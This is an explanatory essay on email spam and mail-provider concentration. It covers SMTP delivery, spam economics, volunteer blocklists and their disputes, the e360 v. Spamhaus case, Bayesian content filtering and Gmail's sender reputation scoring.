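# Spam filtering, the concentration of email, and defences against AI-generated abuse

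## How email works and why spam is hard to stop

Email is a system for sending messages between computers run by different organisations. Spam is unsolicited mail, usually sent in bulk, that aims to advertise something or defraud the recipient. Anyone with an internet connection and a domain name (the part of an address after the @ sign) can run a mail server, a computer that sends and receives email for that domain. Organisations traditionally ran their own, but many now use a mailbox provider, a company that receives, filters and stores mail for its users. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, tracked large samples of domains from 2017 to 2021 and found that a handful of providers, notably Google and Microsoft, held a dominant and growing position.

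People often name spam as the reason email is concentrated among a few providers. Keeping junk out takes expertise and data, the argument goes, and a large company can spread that cost over more users. In their working paper *The Economics of Spam*, the economists Reiley and Rao (2012) wrote that economies of scale in spam prevention had contributed to this concentration. To judge that explanation, it helps to know how a message travels and where it can be stopped.

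### From sender to mailbox

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025) sets out the latest revision. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves internet standards, says in its draft announcement that the revision intentionally contains no breaking changes.

In an example from Klensin's specification, Smith at bar.com writes to Jones, Green and Brown at foo.com. Smith's mail program first sends the message to bar.com's server, and normally has to log in to do so. Liu and colleagues explain that internet providers use this login to limit outgoing mail to their own customers. With a web service such as Gmail, one company runs both the mail program and the sending server.

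The server at bar.com now has to find the machine that takes mail for foo.com. It looks up foo.com in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names, and asks for the MX (mail exchanger) record, which names that machine. A domain can publish several MX records, each with a preference number. The sending server tries the lowest number first and goes on to the next if that machine does not respond. If the domain has no MX record, the sending server tries the domain's own address. If the DNS is temporarily unavailable, the sending server queues the message and tries again later.

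The owner of a domain can point its MX record at any server that will accept the mail. The University of California, San Diego, publishes a record with the name inbound.ucsd.edu, which looks like a campus machine. Liu and colleagues traced that name to a numerical address belonging to Proofpoint, a mail filtering company. The university could move to a competitor by editing the record, without changing anyone's email address.

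Once bar.com's server has the right address, it opens a connection and receives a greeting. It then sends a series of short commands, each of which gets a numbered reply. It gives its own name (the EHLO command), then the address to which error reports should go (MAIL FROM), then the recipients one at a time (RCPT TO). The reply is 250 (OK) for Jones and Brown, but 550 (a refusal) for Green, who has no mailbox at foo.com. The sending server then transmits the text and ends it with a line that contains only a full stop.

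Another 250 reply completes the handover. The receiving server must then either deliver the message or report the failure. It puts the message in the mailbox or holds it for further processing, which may include spam filtering. Jones may find the message in the inbox or the junk folder, or may not find it at all.

### What the protocol leaves open

This exchange did not require foo.com to have heard of bar.com. The two have no contract, and no central authority licensed bar.com to send email. Email is federated, meaning that independently run servers exchange messages under a common protocol. This openness arguably helped the early internet spread, because newcomers could join without permission.

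The receiving server also had no way to check that Smith wrote the message. The password went to bar.com, and foo.com receives only what the sending server transmits. Klensin acknowledges that SMTP has no mechanism to ensure that the originator of a message is real, and that even a fairly casual user can connect directly to a receiving server and compose a message that seems to come from somebody else.

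A message carries two sender addresses. One is on the "envelope", in the MAIL FROM command, and the other is in the From line that Jones reads. SMTP does not require them to match, just as a post office does not compare the return address on an envelope with the letterhead inside. The difference can be useful, for example when an assistant sends mail on a manager's behalf or a newsletter's publisher wants error reports sent to a separate address. Klensin therefore considers attempts to stop people from entering addresses other than their own "largely misguided". Three later standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, nevertheless allow some checking of the sender. A domain's owner can use them to list the servers that may send its mail, sign that mail, and specify what receivers should do with mail that fails the checks.

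Despite this openness, a server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site that runs it. Klensin calls this principle well established, but warns that sites will threaten the ubiquity of email if they take excessive advantage of it. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a companion document awaiting publication, describe a case where refusal is already normal practice. A receiver may turn away a sending server if the name the server announces does not match its address in the DNS, because the mismatch suggests that the server is badly configured at best and abusive at worst.

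So anybody may send and nobody has to accept. Most spam defences are ways of deciding when to use the right to refuse.

### The economics of spam

For some years, social pressure helped limit spam. Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, dates the first reported case to 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new computer system to over 400 subscribers of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services in more than six thousand groups on Usenet, an early discussion network. Both senders faced serious consequences, and the law firm went out of business. But such punishment only works on identifiable senders with something to lose. Laws have a similar weakness because, as Ferrara notes, a spam operation can move to a country with looser rules.

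The incentive to send spam depends on the cost of sending one message, *c*, and the profit on one sale before the cost of sending, *m*. A mailing breaks even when the share of messages that lead to a sale equals *c/m*.

Suppose a sale brings in $50. If a paper letter costs 50 cents to print and post, the sender breaks even with one buyer in every 100 recipients. If a million emails cost $20 to send, a spammer breaks even with one buyer in 2.5 million. Two buyers per million would bring in $100, an $80 profit, so the spammer has good reason to send another million.

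The other 999,998 recipients gain nothing. If each spends two seconds deleting the message, together they lose about 555 hours, worth roughly $11,000 at $20 an hour, so that someone else can make $80. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality. Mailbox providers and network operators also bear costs, because they have to carry and process the junk.

If a filter stops 19 messages out of 20, the spammer pays for 20 messages to get one delivered, so the break-even rate rises twentyfold, to one buyer in 125,000 people reached. That is still very low compared with the rate for the paper letter. Filtering also gives the spammer a reason to find cheaper ways to send messages, or to write ones that look less like spam.

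Published estimates suggest a similar imbalance. In the journal version of *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year. They put the gross worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants who advertise through them at about $200 million, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The revenue figure draws on the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. Because the costs are American and the revenue is worldwide, a like-for-like ratio would be higher. In the working paper, Reiley and Rao estimated that spam's ratio of social loss to private gain was at least 100 times that of car pollution and three times that of car theft.

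These figures are old and were rough to begin with. Other authors often cited a cost of $50 billion. The $20 billion is the cost with filters in place, and Rao and Reiley note that it would be much higher without private investment in anti-spam technology. Even if the exact ratio is off, the harm is so much larger than the gain that receivers will pay for strong defences, while the spammer needs only a few successes to carry on.

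### Two ways for a filter to fail

A filter can let spam through, or it can block a message that the recipient wanted. The second error, called a false positive, is much worse for most people, because spam in the inbox takes only a couple of seconds to delete, while missing a job offer may be a serious loss.

Lowering a filter's threshold for treating a message as spam lets through less spam but blocks more wanted mail, and raising it does the reverse. If losing a wanted message is 99 times as bad as receiving an unwanted one, it makes sense to block a message only when the chance that it is spam is above 99 per cent. How sure the receiver can be depends partly on the message and partly on who sent it.

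The table illustrates this with invented numbers. For both groups of senders, the filter flags 99 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of wanted mail.

| | Senders with a good record | Unknown senders |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Spam among them | 100 | 9,000 |
| Wanted mail among them | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| Spam that the filter flags | 99 | 8,910 |
| Wanted mail that the filter flags | 99 | 10 |
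| Chance that a flagged message is spam | 50% | 99.9% |

Under the 99 per cent rule, the receiver should deliver flagged mail from senders with a good record and block flagged mail from unknown senders. All the false positives are then messages from unknown senders. This happens even without prejudice against newcomers, because most mail from strangers is spam. The general picture supports that assumption, as Klensin reports that many server operators find that undesirable bulk mail vastly exceeds the mail people want.

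This is why receivers keep a sender reputation, a score that they compute from a sender's past behaviour and use to judge its next message. This makes it hard for anyone who sets up a new server to build a good reputation, because that requires sending mail that recipients welcome, and blocked mail never reaches them.

Greylisting is a mild version of the same preference. As Ferrara describes it, the receiving server refuses the first message from a dubious server to a given recipient, records the attempt, and lets later ones through. Spammers rarely try again, but properly run mail servers do, so legitimate mail from an unfamiliar server is only delayed.

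Stronger measures can be harder to notice. If the receiving server refuses a message during the SMTP exchange, the sending server gets a refusal code and can tell its user. If the receiving server accepts the message and a filter then flags it as spam, the operator can send an error report or delete the message silently. An error report may go to an innocent person whose address the spammer forged, so the standard's default is to send none for hostile mail. Silent deletion avoids that, but Klensin calls it "extremely dangerous", because people expect mail either to arrive or to come back. If the filter was wrong, the sender may never find out that the message wasn't delivered.

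Secrecy also limits recourse, the means to learn why a message failed and to get the decision changed. Ferrara suspects that much of the best work on spam detection stays private, partly because the large providers want to keep a competitive advantage and partly because spammers would use the details to get around the filters. Recourse still matters when a filter is accurate overall. Ferrara cites Cisco's advertising for one of its filtering products, which promises fewer than one false positive in a million. Even if a filter achieves that on average, its rate can be much higher for the small part of legitimate mail that comes from unfamiliar servers.

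### Concentration and gatekeeping

Concentration is the share of users, domains or traffic that the few largest operators hold. Gatekeeping, by contrast, is the power of one operator to decide whether others can reach people who are not its own customers. A provider with half the world's mailboxes that accepted every message would be large without being a gatekeeper. Size does make a refusal matter more, because a block by a provider with one user in a thousand is a nuisance, while a block by a provider with a third of all users may force the sender to give up running a server.

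Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) defines centralization as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" an internet function. The document belongs to the series in which internet engineers publish their standards and related papers, but it represents Nottingham's own views rather than a consensus. Centralization differs from problems such as a cut cable or a failed server. Engineers can deal with those by spreading the work over more machines, but the same few entities may still control the function afterwards.

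The harms that Nottingham lists include the chokepoint effect, in which a third party that others cannot avoid can shape or deny what they do. Others that bear closely on spam include the risk that a flaw in one large system affects many people at once, and the advantage a large provider gains from seeing data that its smaller rivals do not, which it can use to improve its service further. Spam filtering seems a natural example of this advantage, because a filter learns from the mail that passes through it.

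Nottingham does not treat centralization as bad in itself. Some functions need it, including the DNS lookup that starts every email delivery, which relies on a single agreed directory of names. Scale can also lower costs, and complex, risky work such as card payments benefits from specialists. Central control can be a good way to impose rules that most people want. A concentrated market does not necessarily break competition law, and courts and regulators decide whether it does. Nottingham finds centralization most worrying when people do not broadly regard it as necessary or beneficial, when it has no checks or accountability, when it favours participants that others cannot easily displace, or when it threatens the features that made the internet successful.

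One of Nottingham's tests is how easily users can switch to another provider. An email customer who dislikes a provider's filter can leave, but a sender whose mail it blocks is not a customer and cannot make the recipients switch. Providers may therefore face more market pressure to keep out spam than to avoid blocking small senders, particularly if recipients never learn what they missed.

Email is the case with the longest record, and Nottingham uses it to show that federation alone does not prevent concentration. The conditions that produced spam now exist in many other places, because AI systems have made it cheap to produce convincing scam calls, fake accounts, forged photographs and floods of automated website visits, as well as spam itself. Many of the defences that targets are building also depend on telling known parties from unknown ones. Do defences against AI-generated abuse create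 the same pressure towards a few large operators, and do those operators then become gatekeepers?

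## Volunteer blocklists, from 1997

The administrator of one mail server sees only a tiny part of the world's spam. In the late 1990s administrators began to pool what they knew in blocklists, published lists of addresses or domains whose mail receivers can choose to refuse. Volunteers ran many of the early lists, most of which contained IP addresses, the numerical addresses of machines on the internet.

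### How a lookup works

Most operators publish their blocklists through the DNS, the same directory that tells a sending server where to deliver mail. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, sets out the convention, using the imaginary list bad.example.com. Suppose that a machine with the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses this list. The server then takes these steps:

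1. It reverses the four numbers in the address to get 99.2.0.192. (Domain names begin with their most specific part, while IP addresses end with it.)
2. It adds the list's name to get 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It looks up that name in the DNS, as if it belonged to an ordinary machine.
4. It reads the answer. If the name does not exist, the sender is not on the list. If the answer is an address, conventionally 127.0.0.2, the sender is on it.

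The address 127.0.0.2 is only a code for "listed", and the server should never try to contact it. An entry can also include a line of text with the reason, which the receiving server often copies into its refusal so that the sender's administrator can find out what went wrong. A spam filter can treat a listing as one sign among several instead of refusing the message outright.

All this can happen before the server receives any of the message. A school with one server can use the same list as a national internet provider, so operators did not need to be large to know about spammers.

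### The Realtime Blackhole List

Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, two internet engineers, began keeping a list in 1997. It contained addresses that had sent them spam or done something else they found objectionable, according to an earlier draft by Levine (2008). Vixie described the list's origins to a Harvard class in 1999. According to the class notes, the Berkman Center's *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, a bulk mailer called Cyber Promotions used relays to make its mail hard to block. Vixie blocked the company anyway, and many other operators followed.

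At first Rand and Vixie distributed the list as a feed for routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. A network that used the feed cut off all contact with the listed addresses, including web traffic, but many administrators only wanted to refuse email. In *History Question*, Vixie (2008) credits the solution to Eric Ziegast, who worked at Vixie's company. While tidying the settings of the company's mail software in October 1997, Ziegast converted the feed into DNS records and wrote a four-line rule to look them up.

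A Californian non-profit company, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), ran the list, which became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL). Use of the list was free (Post, 2000, *What Larry Doesn't Get*). MAPS listed networks that sent spam and networks that supported it, for example by hosting a website that spam advertised. It also listed networks for running open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anybody, because these helped spammers hide where their mail came from. Vixie told the Harvard class that MAPS even listed people who sold spam software but had never sent spam.

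In 1999 MAPS had three full-time staff and five volunteers, and was adding about 80 spammers a week to its list and removing about half as many. According to a defender of MAPS in *Stealth Blocking* (2001), a mailing-list thread of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), it acted only on nominations from third parties and took a very long time to confirm them. Any board member could remove an entry, even if another disagreed, so a listed network needed to convince only one person. Outsiders could check whether a particular address was listed, and why, but they had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the whole list.

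ORBS, a rival list, automatically looked for open relays and listed them without notice. A participant on the NANOG mailing list (2000) explained that ORBS needed very little proof to list or remove somebody, whereas MAPS wanted several credible, independent reports.

MIT's network manager told the Harvard class that getting off ORBS was harder than that. The university had too many computers on campus to prevent listings, and it ended up on a separate ORBS list that took more "begging" to leave. Being MIT helped, and some companies also made an exception for the university so that they could keep using ORBS against everyone else. The notes call this "Justice for the Mighty". A small company could hardly have expected the same treatment.

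### Lessig and Post on private rule-making

In *The Spam Wars*, a magazine column dated 31 December 1998, Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, attacked the blocklists and predicted a war between "spam vigilantes" and the internet providers that resisted them. Lessig argued that people should decide "fundamental policy questions about how the Net will work" together, in a setting where they could dissent without punishment, rather than leave them to vigilantes. Lessig admitted that no such setting existed on the internet and that nobody knew what could replace the vigilantes. In 2002, in eWeek's *A Bounty on Spammers*, Lessig granted that they were "well-meaning souls" but still called them vigilantes.

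David Post, a law professor at Temple University, defended the RBL in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* (2000). He described it as a kind of group boycott and thought it was a reasonable way to deal with spam, mainly because MAPS could not force anybody to take part. Internet providers chose to use the list, and customers chose their provider. A former MAPS employee made a similar point in Spam Resource (2001), writing that MAPS could not interfere between two sites unless somebody invited it to. A law against spam would have to define spam, and the government could enforce it by seizing property or jailing people, which Post considered harsher than shunning.

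Post also denied that people have to make every important choice collectively. The English language shapes social life, but it develops through many uncoordinated decisions, and nobody wants a ministry to plan it. Post thought the rules of the internet could develop in the same way. One weakness of the comparison is that someone who dislikes a new word can keep using the old one, while a sender on a blocklist cannot reach the people whose server uses it.

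Lessig and Post agreed that technical designs embed values and that concentrated power is dangerous. But Post thought Lessig had assumed, without showing it, that commerce left to itself would concentrate power.

The Harvard class pressed Post on how much choice people had. MIT's network manager pointed out that anyone in Cambridge who wanted broadband could buy it only from MediaOne, and would have to accept whatever list it used. Jonathan Zittrain, who led the discussion, doubted that customers knew about the lists, and asked what would happen if only one or two internet providers were left in an area. Post replied that this was not the current situation, but conceded that a single dominant list, or one that Microsoft built into its software, would be more worrying. Vixie expected the lists to consolidate, and admitted that the project sounded bad from the outside, because one person could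 block a large part of the internet without any accountability.

In a survey at the end of the session, most of the law students thought that private boycott lists were not accountable enough, and most people in the room hoped that the RBL was not filtering their mail. Zittrain shared the doubts about accountability but was happy to have the filtering.

### What happened to bystanders

Some lists harmed people who had not sent spam, which seems to strengthen Lessig's complaint about accountability. Graham writes in *The Destiny of Blacklists* that MAPS listed mail servers it knew were not sources of spam. If MAPS suspected a company of spamming, it might list the mail server of the firm that hosted the company's website. Everyone else who used that server then had trouble sending mail, and the host had to delete the suspect's site to get its other customers unblocked.

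Some internet providers still used the router version of the RBL, which blocked web traffic too. In May 2001 The Register (2001) reported that many people could not reach the websites of Macromedia, a software company, and Peacefire, which offered software for getting round filters. Visitors saw only a message that the site was not responding. This is a problem for Post's defence, because customers cannot leave a provider over a block they do not know about.

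SPEWS, an anonymously run list, widened its listings on purpose. According to a reader of its discussions who posted on the NANOG mailing list, it first listed the spammer's addresses. If the internet provider did nothing, SPEWS added neighbouring customers, who might then complain or move elsewhere, and eventually it listed the whole provider. A provider that earns money from a spammer has little incentive to act while only the spammer's addresses are blocked, and it can simply give the spammer new ones. Wider listings put more pressure on the provider, but they work only by hurting innocent customers.

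SpamCop, which relied on reports from users, acted much faster than MAPS. *Keystone SpamKops* describes how one report took down the website of Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, in 2002. Somebody had complained about an unwanted message that mentioned the site, although Felten had not sent it. SpamCop put the site on its list, and Felten's internet provider shut it off. Felten was not allowed to see the message, learn who had complained or answer the accusation. *SpamCop Responses* replies to readers who defended the service. Some said it was slower to act than its rivals, and Felten answered that, if so, the rivals were presumably doing even more damage.

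Declan McCullagh, a journalist with libertarian views, had a similar experience. In November 2002 SpamCop listed all 256 addresses beginning with 216.110.36, including one that belonged to a site he ran. McCullagh (2002) defended SpamCop's right to publish an inaccurate list and his own right to criticise it, and recommended a different filter. Three days later he wrote that SpamCop had reportedly backed down, although its website still said that it listed whole blocks. Post had hoped for this kind of correction, but McCullagh had a large audience. In March 2003 McCullagh (2003), in *Spamcop again blocks legit site, reportedly takes out Tucows*, complained that mistaken or malicious reports could still put a site on the list.

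Critics called listing whole address ranges "digital redlining", after the American practice of refusing loans to entire neighbourhoods. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, recall the phrase but also point out that people could argue about these lists in public. The criteria were relatively transparent, and listed parties had procedures for getting removed.

Engineers eventually wrote guidelines for running these lists in an IETF draft, which calls for prompt removals and requires operators to disclose whether they list innocent neighbours deliberately. Another passage, which CircleID (2011) reproduced, warns that charging for removal comes close to a "protection racket". Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) reported that the final document advised administrators to avoid lists that charged for removal. The advice came 15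 years after the RBL began, and its effect depended on administrators following it.

### e360 v. Spamhaus

Courts were another possible recourse. Media3, an internet provider that MAPS accused of being friendly to spammers, asked a federal court in Massachusetts to intervene. McCullagh (2001) reported in *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* that the court refused because the accusation appeared to be accurate.

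The best-known case involved Spamhaus, a British non-profit founded by Steve Linford. Spamhaus publishes a list of addresses that internet providers use to block spam, and also kept the Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO). In *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, Judge Ripple (2007) describes ROKSO as a "3 strikes list" of people and businesses that at least three internet providers had thrown off for breaking their rules.

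In December 2003 Spamhaus added e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Illinois, and its operator David Linhardt. The company said that no provider had ever thrown it off and that it had told Spamhaus so, without success. It sued for defamation and for interference with its business. Spamhaus first filed a defence, then withdrew it and let the court rule against it by default. The sums changed a great deal over the next five years:

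| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Default judgment, 2006 | $11,715,000 awarded |
| e360's revised estimate, 2008 | $135 million claimed |
| Exhibit prepared for trial | $122,271,346 claimed |
| Final argument at trial | $30,000,000 claimed |
| Judgment after trial, 2010 | $27,002 awarded |
| Second appeal, 2011 | $3 awarded |

The Seventh Circuit (2007) threw out the first award because it rested only on Linhardt's own statement. The court also struck down an order against Spamhaus as too broad and questionable under the constitutional protection of free speech. e360 then missed deadlines and named 16 new witnesses late, and the trial judge excluded them. In the final ruling, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Judge Hamilton (2011) rejected the remaining $27,000 because e360 had calculated its lost revenue instead of its lost profit.

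The $3 award did little to settle whether a blocklist may list a company against its will. Spamhaus lost by default, so no court decided whether e360 was a spammer. Eric Goldman's blog notes that Spamhaus also had a plausible defence under Section 230, an American law that protects filtering decisions, but that it was lost amid the procedural problems.

When e360 wanted to question Spamhaus's staff about how many of e360's messages the list had blocked, Hamilton replied that they were unlikely to know. Spamhaus "did not actually block any email", and it gave its list away without recording who used it. Blocklists were voluntary because their publishers left the blocking to others, but this also made it hard for a listed sender to prove any loss, which supports Lessig's worry about accountability.

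Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, but according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dealing with spam still tends to fall on individuals and private companies.

### Botnets, rented addresses and Spamhaus in 2026

Blocklists work best against spammers who keep using the same addresses. From mid-2001, according to CircleID, spammers used viruses to install mail programs on other people's computers. A network of such machines, called a botnet, can send spam from a huge number of addresses, so blocking any one address stops very little.

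Blocklist operators responded by listing addresses that internet providers assign temporarily to home users, assuming that no proper mail server would use them. Menahem and Puzis (2012), in *Detecting Spammers via Aggregated Historical Data Set*, say that this significantly reduces the impact of botnets. It also makes it very difficult to run a mail server from an ordinary home connection, even for someone who has never sent spam.

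Spammers had other ways to change addresses. They could rent a server, use it until a blocklist added its address, and then rent another, leaving the next customer with an address that had a bad reputation. Menahem and Puzis describe spammers who briefly hijacked other networks' addresses, or who looked for addresses with good reputations that bankrupt companies had left behind. Some bots used free webmail accounts, so the spam came from the webmail provider's servers. Blocking a large provider's servers would also block mail from its legitimate users, as ORBS's subscribers had found with MIT.

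People disagreed about how much this mattered. On a network operators' mailing list in 2005, J.D. Falk wrote that boycotts had worked well when spammers were stationary. Leibzon (2005) replied that many still were, because they controlled the infected computers from fixed servers whose hosts tolerated the abuse. But a list that includes only the infected computers cannot easily put pressure on those hosts.

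Menahem and Puzis examined a week of mail at a large European provider, about 9.5 million messages that had already passed its blocklist. A content filter classed about 12 per cent of them, more than a million, as spam. Menahem and Puzis's own method caught more than 94 per cent of this spam with a false positive rate below half a per cent, but it learned from the provider's records of past senders, which a small server would not have had.

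One internet provider closed the blocklist it had offered for free because spammers were launching attacks to knock list operators offline, according to a statement on CircleID.

Gamba and colleagues describe a shift from shared lists to machine-learning filters trained on many customers' mail. The new filters coped better with large volumes of constantly changing spam, but they were private, and senders could not find out why a message had failed. The concentration that Post considered hypothetical in 1999 happened, but among mailbox providers instead of blocklists. Gamba and colleagues do not settle whether better filtering required the loss of public scrutiny.

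Spamhaus outlasted most of its early rivals, and in 2026 its lists serve mainly as a first filter. A server can use them to refuse the most obvious spam with little processing, then examine the rest more closely. Spamhaus once said, as quoted by Harvard Blogs, that its recommended setup would reject about 85 per cent of an average mail server's incoming traffic. That is Spamhaus's own estimate, but it is plausible because surveys cited by Menahem and Puzis found that 76 to 90 per cent of email in that period was abusive.

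A large provider can learn much of this from its own mail, but a small server has to get it from somebody else. A Spamhaus listing can also do more harm to a small server, because everyone who uses the list may refuse its mail at once, and few will make an exception for a sender they have never heard of.

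## Spam filters that learn, and sender reputation at Gmail

Blocklists filter messages by where they came from. Filters can also use a message's content, and many early ones did so with handwritten rules. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes six months of work on such rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the wanted mail. But the last few per cent of the spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives. Graham then wrote software that learned from examples, and it immediately worked better.

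### A filter that one person can train

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones. The software counted how often each word occurred in each collection and turned the counts into a probability, *p*, that a message containing the word is spam:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + 2*w*)

Here *s* is the number of times the word occurs in the spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and *w* is the same figure for the wanted mail. Graham doubled *w* to make false positives less likely. If a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 wanted ones, *s* is 0.05, *w* is 0.0025 and *p* is about 0.91. The software keeps *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word counts as proof. A word that has not appeared before gets 0.4, because Graham thought unfamiliar words were probably innocent.

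When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₅) / [(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₅) + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₁₅)]

Suppose a message has three informative words, with spam probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20. Multiplying them gives 0.1881, and multiplying their complements (0.01, 0.05 and 0.80) gives 0.0004. The combined spam probability is 0.1881 / (0.1881 + 0.0004), or about 0.998. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so this message goes in the junk folder.

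The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The three words give odds of 99 to 1, 19 to 1 and 1 to 4 that the message is spam, and multiplying them gives about 470 to 1. Without the innocent word the odds would have been four times as high, but the other two words still make the message very likely to be spam.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, under two simplifying assumptions. The first is that spam and wanted mail are equally likely before the filter reads the message. The second is that words appear independently, which is false, because a message that contains "unsubscribe" is more likely to contain "click". The filter therefore counts some evidence twice, and its scores tend to be too extreme. This probably helps explain why Graham found few messages with scores near the middle.

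On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no wanted ones. This was a small test, and a programmer's mail may be unusually easy to tell from spam. The name of the programming language "Lisp" appeared often in Graham's wanted mail and never in the spam, so it was strong evidence that a message was wanted. The same kind of evidence let one advertisement through, because it happened to mention several programming languages and the name of a friend. POPFile, another program that learns from its owner's mail, was 95 per cent accurate within a day and nearly 99 per cent accurate after two months, according to Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam*.

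This kind of filter needed only one person's mail and a second delete button to label spam for training. Graham wanted everyone to have a separately trained filter, partly because people disagree about what spam is and partly because a spammer cannot easily tune a message to get past many different filters. A single filter for a billion mailboxes lacks that protection.

But somebody has to sort the spam, and the server has to receive and process the whole message before the filter can judge it. Menahem and Puzis consider content filters the most accurate defence but also the most resource-intensive. They found that judging senders first could let a large provider skip the content check on about 82 per cent of its incoming mail.

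### How Gmail scores senders

Taylor (2006), a Google engineer, described in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* how Gmail judged mail by the record of the domain that sent it.

Gmail first had to establish which domain had sent a message, since anyone can put any address in the From line. It used SPF and DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM. Many domains had adopted neither, so Gmail also guessed which servers were likely to belong to a domain. These methods identified the sending domain for about 74 per cent of wanted mail but only about 40 per cent of spam, according to Metro's (2007) summary of the paper in a mailing-list post, *Gmail's spam filtering*.

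For each domain, Gmail then counted how many messages its filters had classed as spam, how often users had clicked "Report Spam" on a message in the inbox, and how often they had clicked "Not Spam" on one in the spam folder. From these counts it computed a score between 0 (all spam) and 100 (all wanted). As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a shop sends 10,000 messages, and the filters put 9,600 in inboxes and 400 in spam folders. Users report 300 of the messages in their inboxes and click "Not Spam" on 100 in their spam folders. That leaves 9,400 wanted messages out of 10,000, and a score of 94.

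When another message arrived from the shop, Gmail could look up the shop's score. In Metro's example, mail from a domain scoring below 5 goes to the spam folder, mail from a domain scoring above 80 goes to the inbox, and only the rest goes through a statistical filter. Metro also understood the paper to mean that a user's own verdict on a sender overrode the general score for that user.

Most domains were clearly good or clearly spammy. In passages of the paper quoted in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007), Taylor reported that spammy domains clustered around zero and good ones between 90 and 100. Many of the messages in between came from legitimate bulk senders with poor habits. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to whitelist it. Buchheit, who created Gmail, liked the system because eBay got reliable delivery without paying for it, at a time when large internet providers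 were reportedly planning to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery.

Taylor was confident that a score near zero was correct, because "if our users disagreed with us, they would unmark spam on them". A year later, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen acknowledged in *The War Against Spam* that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder. If nobody looks there to click "Not Spam", a domain's score stays low whether or not the domain deserves it. Letting spam through is an easier mistake to correct, because people see the spam in their inbox. But many users never report it, and the system may learn from the unreported messages that a new kind of spam is wanted mail.

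Taylor and colleagues describe how spammers also adapted, using software to open thousands of accounts at free email services, whose domains had good reputations. The services required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, so the spammers got people to solve the puzzles. Some did it for pay, and others thought they were unlocking a website.

### The advantage of a million inboxes

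A reputation score is more reliable when it is based on more messages. Suppose recipients report as spam 0.1 per cent of messages from a well-run newsletter and 1 per cent from a newsletter that bought its list of addresses. The table compares what a large provider and a small server would see if each newsletter sent one message to every user.

| | Provider with 1,000,000 users | Server with 50 users |
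|---|---|---|
| Expected reports, well-run newsletter | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Expected reports, bought list | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no reports, well-run newsletter | practically 0% | 95% |
| Chance of no reports, bought list | practically 0% | 61% |

The large provider can tell the two newsletters apart, because chance would move the totals by only about 30 reports for one and 100 for the other. On the small server, the most likely result for both newsletters is no reports. After 50 messages without a complaint, its operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true complaint rate is below about 6 per cent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, a limit that Google uses, the operator would need about 1,000 messages without a complaint, or 20 for each user.

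Most senders would not write to all fifty users on the small server. Google (2022) told the US Federal Election Commission that more than 1.5 billion people used Gmail each month. A domain that writes to a million of them reaches about one in 1,500. If it reached the same proportion of people on other services, there would be about a 97 per cent chance that none of the fifty users had ever received mail from it.

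Size also helps a provider react quickly. If a scammer sends a message to a million Gmail users and one recipient in a hundred reports it, Gmail has about 100 reports after the first 10,000 deliveries and can divert the other 990,000. A small server has probably received most of its copies by the time any of its users complains.

But a provider gets most of this advantage well before it has a million users. With 10,000 messages, the well-run newsletter would get about 10 reports and the other about 100, a difference that is still easy to see. A provider with a few hundred thousand users could judge a big newsletter almost as well as Google can. Even a server with fifty users could recognise a sender that half of them report.

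Senders of little mail are harder for any provider to judge. The week of mail that Menahem and Puzis studied came from 678,509 IP addresses, an average of 14 messages each, and one mistaken spam report in 14 messages gives a complaint rate of 7 per cent. A score for such a sender has to draw on other evidence, such as the behaviour of its neighbours. In the same data, the first number in a sender's IP address, which up to 16 million machines can share, was a much better guide to whether a message was spam than the part that identifies the individual machine. The owner of a small, well-run server can do very little about how its neighbours behave.

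Small servers could in principle pool their users' reports. Taylor hoped that somebody would offer such a service for everyone, and *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) presented a system for organisations to combine their records of senders. Buchheit hoped that Google would publish its own scores. A developer of SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, replied that many companies had reputation data but that the old blocklists were still the only public source.

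### What senders can find out

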